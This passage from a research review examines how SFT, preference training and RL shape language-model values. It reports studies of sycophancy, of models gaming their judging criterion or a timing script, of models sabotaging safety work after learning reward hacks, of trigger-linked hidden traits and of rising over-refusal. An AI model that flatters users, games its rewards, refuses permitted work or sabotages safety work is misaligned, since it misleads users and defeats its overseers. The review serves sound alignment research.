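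Kowal and colleagues tested such scores on datasets in which half the examples were benign and half had faults such as bad medical advice or mistakes in mathematics. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the models and measured how malicious or sycophantic the models became. This substantially reduced the traits, while training only on the highest-scoring examples often made them stronger than training on the full dataset did.

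Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, or 57 seconds with a simpler version that skips the subtraction. Influence functions, an established method that estimates each example's effect on the model's parameters, took 1,161 seconds. But the two faster methods work best when the training data resembles the situations where the trait will appear. They were less reliable for the mathematical mistakes, where the simpler version sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

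Yang and colleagues used the simpler kind of score to trace sycophancy through three training pipelines. They checked their directions by adding them to the models' activations while the models answered new questions. On a scale of 0 to 100, sycophancy rose from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 in OLMo 3, so their ranking of OLMo 3's datasets deserves less confidence. They also didn't subtract the models' own responses, so a high-scoring dataset may just resemble what a model already does.

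Scoring examples one at a time is even less useful when the trait is spread thinly across a dataset. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when challenged. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Half of the DPO data paired a preferred response from Qwen3 32B with a rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic, but the responses looked neutral. Only 11 examples in the whole dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model abandoning a correct answer.

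Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses, the rate fell to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 examples flagged by an activation-based method made little difference. SFT on the preferred responses also raised sycophancy, but by less than half as much as DPO, which suggests that the contrast between the two teachers caused much of the increase.

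This result partly conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that preference training adds little sycophancy. On their rebuttal test, DPO raised the same model's score by only 3.3 points. But Blank and colleagues challenged each answer only once, while Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals. DPO may therefore have made the model more likely to give in to mild pressure without much changing its response to strong pressure.

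### When clean data makes a bad trait stronger

Diluting bad training examples with good ones can backfire, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that Qwen3 8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the student answered in German on 72% of prompts mentioning Michael and on none of the others. Training for just as long on only the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

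The same thing happened with misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained a model only on examples in which the assistant games the criterion for judging its work, with an inoculation prompt telling it to do so. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When they replaced 80% of the examples with the model's own good answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, misalignment rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but was only 4.5% under the normal prompt.

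The reason is similar to why harmless prompts containing "kill" help a model refuse more accurately. When every list comes from Michael, the model can't tell whether German goes with Michael or with writing lists of numbers. The clean lists show that it doesn't go with lists in general, which leaves Michael. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple regression model, where the share of the trait that appears on prompts with the trigger is

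$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ is the number of bad examples, $n_c$ is the number of clean ones, and $q$ is how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is for the model to link the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to about 0.76, while adding the same number of unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03.

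The experiments broadly agree with the formula. Clean answers to mathematical word problems left misalignment at 6.0%, while general instructions raised it to 9.7%. The effect also requires a cue that separates the bad examples from the clean ones. When the researchers removed the names from the number lists, the German answers disappeared. However, the experiments used small models and artificial data. With enough bad examples, one model also learned the trait without any clean data, which the formula doesn't predict.

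Ordinary training data could contain such cues by accident. If a developer uses one teacher for legal questions and others for everything else, the student might show that teacher's faults only on legal questions, where a general test could miss them. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify the source before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this. Removing them also wouldn't help when the cue is the subject itself, as in the legal example.

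## Do the taught values last through later training?

Most developers follow SFT with preference training and RL, and customers may fine-tune the model again after release. In several model families, the values a model shows after SFT largely survive the developer's later training, but they seem to survive mainly because that training does little to oppose them. Rewarding different behaviour can undo what SFT taught.

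### Following a model's stances through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how models' positions on public controversies changed during SFT and then during preference training. They started with base versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion).

Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 questions five times each, with 50 questions on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and climate change. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic and treated the result as the model's value on that topic. They define a drift as a change in one of these averages between two points in training.

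SFT shifted the model's values substantially early in training, and the direction depended on the dataset. When Llama 3 3B trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. When the same model trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach views on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which tended to hedge, so this may be another trait inherited from a teacher model.

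They then trained the SFT models on two popular preference datasets with three methods: PPO, the RL algorithm used for InstructGPT; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model. The table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed when the WildChat version of Llama 3 3B trained on one of these datasets, UltraFeedback:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
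| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe this as minimal or no drift, which understates it. All nine changes are in the same direction. SimPO undid nearly half of the neutrality on immigration that the model had gained from SFT, though SFT still had the larger effect.

They attribute the difference to the preference data, in which the preferred and rejected responses usually take similar stances. A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if a response supports a topic and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that training can strengthen or weaken support directly. At the start of training, the push towards support is proportional to

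$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[s(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[s(y)] \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \mathbb{E}\big[s(y_{\text{preferred}}) - s(y_{\text{rejected}})\big]$$

SFT keeps changing the model until it supports the topic as often as the training responses do. How much DPO changes the model depends only on the difference between the paired responses. If 52% of preferred responses and 50% of rejected ones support the topic, the difference is 0.02. If every preferred response supports it and every rejected one opposes it, the difference is 1, which is 50 times as large.

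Bhatia and colleagues tested this with 9,453 prompts, each paired with a supporting and an opposing response written by another model. When they marked the supporting response as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but opposition didn't become its main stance. PPO had almost no effect either way, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its SFT version. The model drifted more when they weakened this penalty.

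Standard preference data therefore tends not to change a model's stances, because it rarely favors responses that conflict with them. Inspecting the data may not be enough to confirm this, since DPO on the neutral-looking response pairs that Blank and colleagues studied made a model much more sycophantic. A model's stance on immigration also poorly predicts whether it will help with a crime or agree with a user's false claim that 7 × 8 is 54.

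### Gemini before and after RL

Google DeepMind made a similar comparison with much larger models and tested their conduct more directly. Its interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pre-training and gave them Gemini's usual SFT. The team then compared them with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as RL. There were four groups of tests:

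- Alignment dilemmas: how often the model makes the wrong decision in a single-prompt scenario, and how often it notices that it is in a test.
- Refusals: its rates of unsafe responses and over-refusal.
- Reward hacking: how often it cheats when asked to optimise a program against a timing script that it can't edit.
- Real use: how often judge models find problems in its responses to 50,000 anonymised user prompts, though many of these findings are probably false alarms.

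The SFT-only models scored close to the production models on these tests, which surprised the team. This included the reward-hacking test, even though one would expect a model to learn to exploit a scoring script during RL.

The team warns against assuming the same is true of other model families, and says it may change in future versions of Gemini. The finding also concerns pre-training and SFT together, so it doesn't show how much SFT alone contributed.

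RL could also have shaped the SFT data. In their write-up of the same team's study of inherited traits, Engels and Nanda point out that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has it, for example through RL. If a teacher trained with RL wrote some of the responses, a student could pick up the effects of RL by imitation. Close scores would then mean that this student didn't need its own RL to behave this way, but a developer without such a teacher might still need RL.

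### Starting points that kept their lead

Anthropic tested persistence more directly by giving different starting models the same RL. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Claude's smaller Haiku class:

1. A baseline with generic SFT, mostly on harmless tasks such as mathematics and coding.
2. A version trained on documents about Claude's constitution, followed by the same generic SFT.
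3. A version trained on the documents, followed by high-quality SFT on harmlessness.
4. A version trained on the documents, followed by high-quality SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained all four models with RL on tasks that target harmlessness. The models that started out better aligned kept their advantage on the constitution tests and in a light version of Anthropic's automated audit. The improvement on the honeypots also lasted. They conclude that the earlier training and RL reinforce each other, producing a better final model than RL alone.

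The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, because all three improved versions had also trained on the documents. The RL also rewarded the kind of conduct the earlier training had taught, so this was a fairly easy test of persistence. A harder test would use RL on coding or other tasks where misconduct can raise the score. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

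### How RLHF can amplify sycophancy

Preference training can also reward the behaviour that a developer used SFT to remove. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when this happens. It considers prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divides the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it.

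Their argument starts with what RLHF does to a model's probabilities. RLHF maximises the reward $r$ while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, $\pi_0$, which is usually the SFT model. If training reaches the ideal solution, the new probability of a response is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the starting model. Adding up the probabilities of the agreeing and correcting responses gives the odds of agreement:

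$$\text{odds after RLHF} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{correct}]}$$

Sycophancy rises if the fraction on the right is greater than one. Suppose every agreeing response earns one point more than every correcting response. The result then depends on how often the SFT model agreed and how hard RLHF pushes:

| Agreement after SFT | After RLHF with $\beta = 1$ | After RLHF with $\beta = 5$ |
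|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues note that amplification almost disappears if the starting model is confident in the right answer regardless of what the user believes. In the example, this holds under mild pressure, but under strong pressure even a model that initially agreed only 1% of the time ends up agreeing in most cases. Good SFT can therefore delay the problem without preventing it.

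When $\beta$ is small, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on whether agreeing or correcting responses have the higher average reward. When $\beta$ is large, a few responses with very high rewards can determine the result. Suppose correcting responses all score 0.5, while 95% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 5% score 4. The agreeing responses have a lower average, 0.2, and with $\beta = 0.1$ sycophancy falls slightly. With $\beta = 2$, the odds of agreement rise 55-fold because the rare flattering responses that score 4 become much more likely. A short RL run could therefore reduce sycophancy while a longer or more aggressive one increased it.

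The next step is to explain why a reward model would favour agreement at all. Its training aims to make the difference in reward between two responses match the log-odds of people preferring one to the other. If the match is perfect, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing response preferred})}{P(\text{correcting response preferred})}\right]$$

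averaged over pairs with one response of each kind. If this number is positive, mild optimisation makes the model more sycophantic.

The reward can favour correction overall even when most comparisons favour agreement, because strong dislike of a few terrible responses can outweigh a mild preference for agreement. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is blatant. The log-odds of preferring agreement are about 0.20 in each of the nine pairs and −2.94 in the tenth, for an average of −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

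Balancing the users' opinions wouldn't remove this bias, because raters could favour agreement with users on both sides of an issue. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may like supportive answers, or may share the user's misconception. They conjecture, but haven't tested, that if shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses.

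They did test whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

This predicted what happened when the researchers sampled several responses from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more responses, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the SFT version.

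The reward favoured correction on most prompts, so preference training won't always make a model more sycophantic. Whether it does will depend on the prompts, the reward model and the strength of the training. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that sycophancy sometimes rose and sometimes fell during training after SFT, although some of that training used DPO or rewards for checkable answers.

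Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agree}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{correct}]}\right\}$$

In the table's example, this is exactly one point, which cancels the bonus for agreeing. But that only returns the model to its starting level, so a model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs after SFT would still agree with 30%. To lower that rate, the developer would need better SFT or a larger penalty. The researchers haven't tested their version of the remedy, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement. A model under strong training pressure might learn to flatter users in ways the detector misses.

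### Does preference training make models safer?

Later training can also add safety that SFT never taught. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared several methods that all started from the same SFT version of LLaMA 7B. The table shows how often each model gave harmful information in response to harmful prompts. PKU-SafeRLHF supplied the safety training data, and the other two datasets were new to the models:

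| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 SFT responses | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

(KTO learns from responses labelled good or bad, without needing pairs. ORPO combines the SFT loss with a loss that favours the preferred response.)

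The SFT model did poorly, but it had trained only on general instructions, while the other methods also used safety data. Janiak and colleagues chose this design to measure the effect of adding safety preferences, so it can't show how SFT would perform with the same safety data. In experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, 500 to 1,000 safety examples in the SFT data were enough to make a similar model much safer.

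The comparison among the other methods is fairer. All of them reduced unsafe responses on familiar prompts, but PPO and DPO did much better than ORPO and KTO on the new datasets. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT part of ORPO's loss may explain its weak generalisation. But KTO's loss has no SFT part, and KTO also did much worse than DPO on DataAdvisor, so the SFT part can't be the only cause of weak generalisation.

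Choosing the best of 16 responses helped surprisingly little on DataAdvisor. If the SFT model had an 8.7% chance of responding safely to each prompt, at least one of 16 responses would be safe for 77% of prompts. But the response the reward model chose was safe for only 26%. Either the SFT model gave safe responses to only a minority of prompts, or the reward model often failed to choose them. In both cases, a developer would do better to teach the SFT model some safe responses than to draw more samples from it.

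### RL on beneficial traits

The strongest evidence that RL can improve values broadly comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers created realistic conversations to test 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user with a deadline in 50 minutes wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots, which would require a firmware update. A good response recommends the least risky option and gives conditions for stopping.

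They replaced 5% of a standard RL mixture with these conversations and compared the result with a model that had the same amount of standard RL. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that weren't part of the training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

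A model trained only on health conversations also behaved better elsewhere, beating the standard model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On one test with impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good conduct can evidently spread from one subject to others, as bad conduct does in emergent misalignment.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the prompts alone could explain the gains. They used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This version did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the version with trait rewards improved on seven. The same prompts can therefore teach different things depending on which responses the training reinforces. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar when they rewrote responses for SFT.

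The new model refused more often, with refusal rates rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is often appropriate, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But refusals don't account for most of the improvement. On prompts that neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The new model also got worse by less than the standard model when a prompt told both to act as a bad medical adviser. Its average score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the standard model's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. A prompt encouraging careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the training hadn't simply made the new model ignore instructions.

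However, the study did not compare RL with SFT, so it does not show whether RL would have done better than training on excellent written responses to the same conversations.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated OpenAI's main experiments with open models and data, since OpenAI hadn't released the details of its own. With GPT-OSS-20B, they reproduced the improvements in new domains, on alignment benchmarks, and under harmful persona prompts. The results were much weaker for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data may not have been good enough for these models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

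The RL method they used, GRPO, makes both explanations plausible. It samples several responses to a prompt, 16 in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 get the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Suppose each response simply passes or fails. This is how often a group would contain both:

| Chance that a response passes | Groups with both passes and failures |
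|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 50% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% |

A model that already behaves well on nearly every training prompt learns little from this kind of RL. Harder prompts or stricter criteria would create more differences to learn from, which is one reason a stronger model may need better data. A model that almost never behaves well also learns little, which is one reason to start with SFT.

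### When later training damages values

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning after a model's release can weaken its safety behaviour, even when the new data is harmless. Mixing in well-chosen safety examples can limit the damage.

RL may make a model's values harder to dislodge in this way. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice, one that had been through beneficial-trait RL and one that had been through no RL. Both became much worse at medicine, but the damage to their wider conduct differed:

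| Test | Change without RL | Change after beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Alignment questions | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's model spec | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The difference in wider conduct is large, but the beneficial traits may explain little of it. The comparison model hadn't had standard RL either, so, as the researchers acknowledge, any long period of RL might have had a similar effect. They suggest that a little SFT may bring out a character only shallowly, while RL entrenches it. If so, RL could also entrench a bad character.

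RL can also damage values without any further fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a 2025 Anthropic study in which models learned about reward hacks from training text and then went through RL on tasks they could cheat at. As the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, three remedies worked in that study: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training to the RLHF stage, and inoculation prompting.

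RL does not affect every model in the same way. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test for whether RL makes a model prioritize its grader's approval over the intended task. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied this test to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect that Apollo Research and OpenAI had reported.

### When is SFT enough?

For some failures, the data may matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it let them try many datasets quickly. They say that RL on the same prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects. This is the most direct comparison of the two methods for teaching values, but they mention it only briefly and give no figures.

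SFT alone is a reasonable choice when a developer can provide examples of the right behavior in the situations that matter and no later training stage rewards the opposite. Refusing direct requests for harm and rejecting incorrect sums meet these conditions. The Gemini results suggest that SFT alone can also be enough for a wider range of behavior, at least when good teacher responses are available.

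RL is more useful when people can recognise a good response more easily than they can write one, or when the developer needs to rank several imperfect responses, as with the question about fireworks. RL also lets the model learn from its own mistakes, including some the developer didn't think to cover with a demonstration.

A team that wants to train flattery out of its model could start with SFT on candid reviews of poems and business plans. Before any RL, it could have the reward model score candid and flattering responses to the same prompts. If the flattering ones score higher, the team should correct the reward before adding more candid SFT data, because RL would undo what that data taught. If the candid ones score higher, RL may strengthen what SFT taught. The team would still need to repeat its sycophancy tests on the final model, since a reward model can favour candour on average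 and still give a few flattering responses very high scores.
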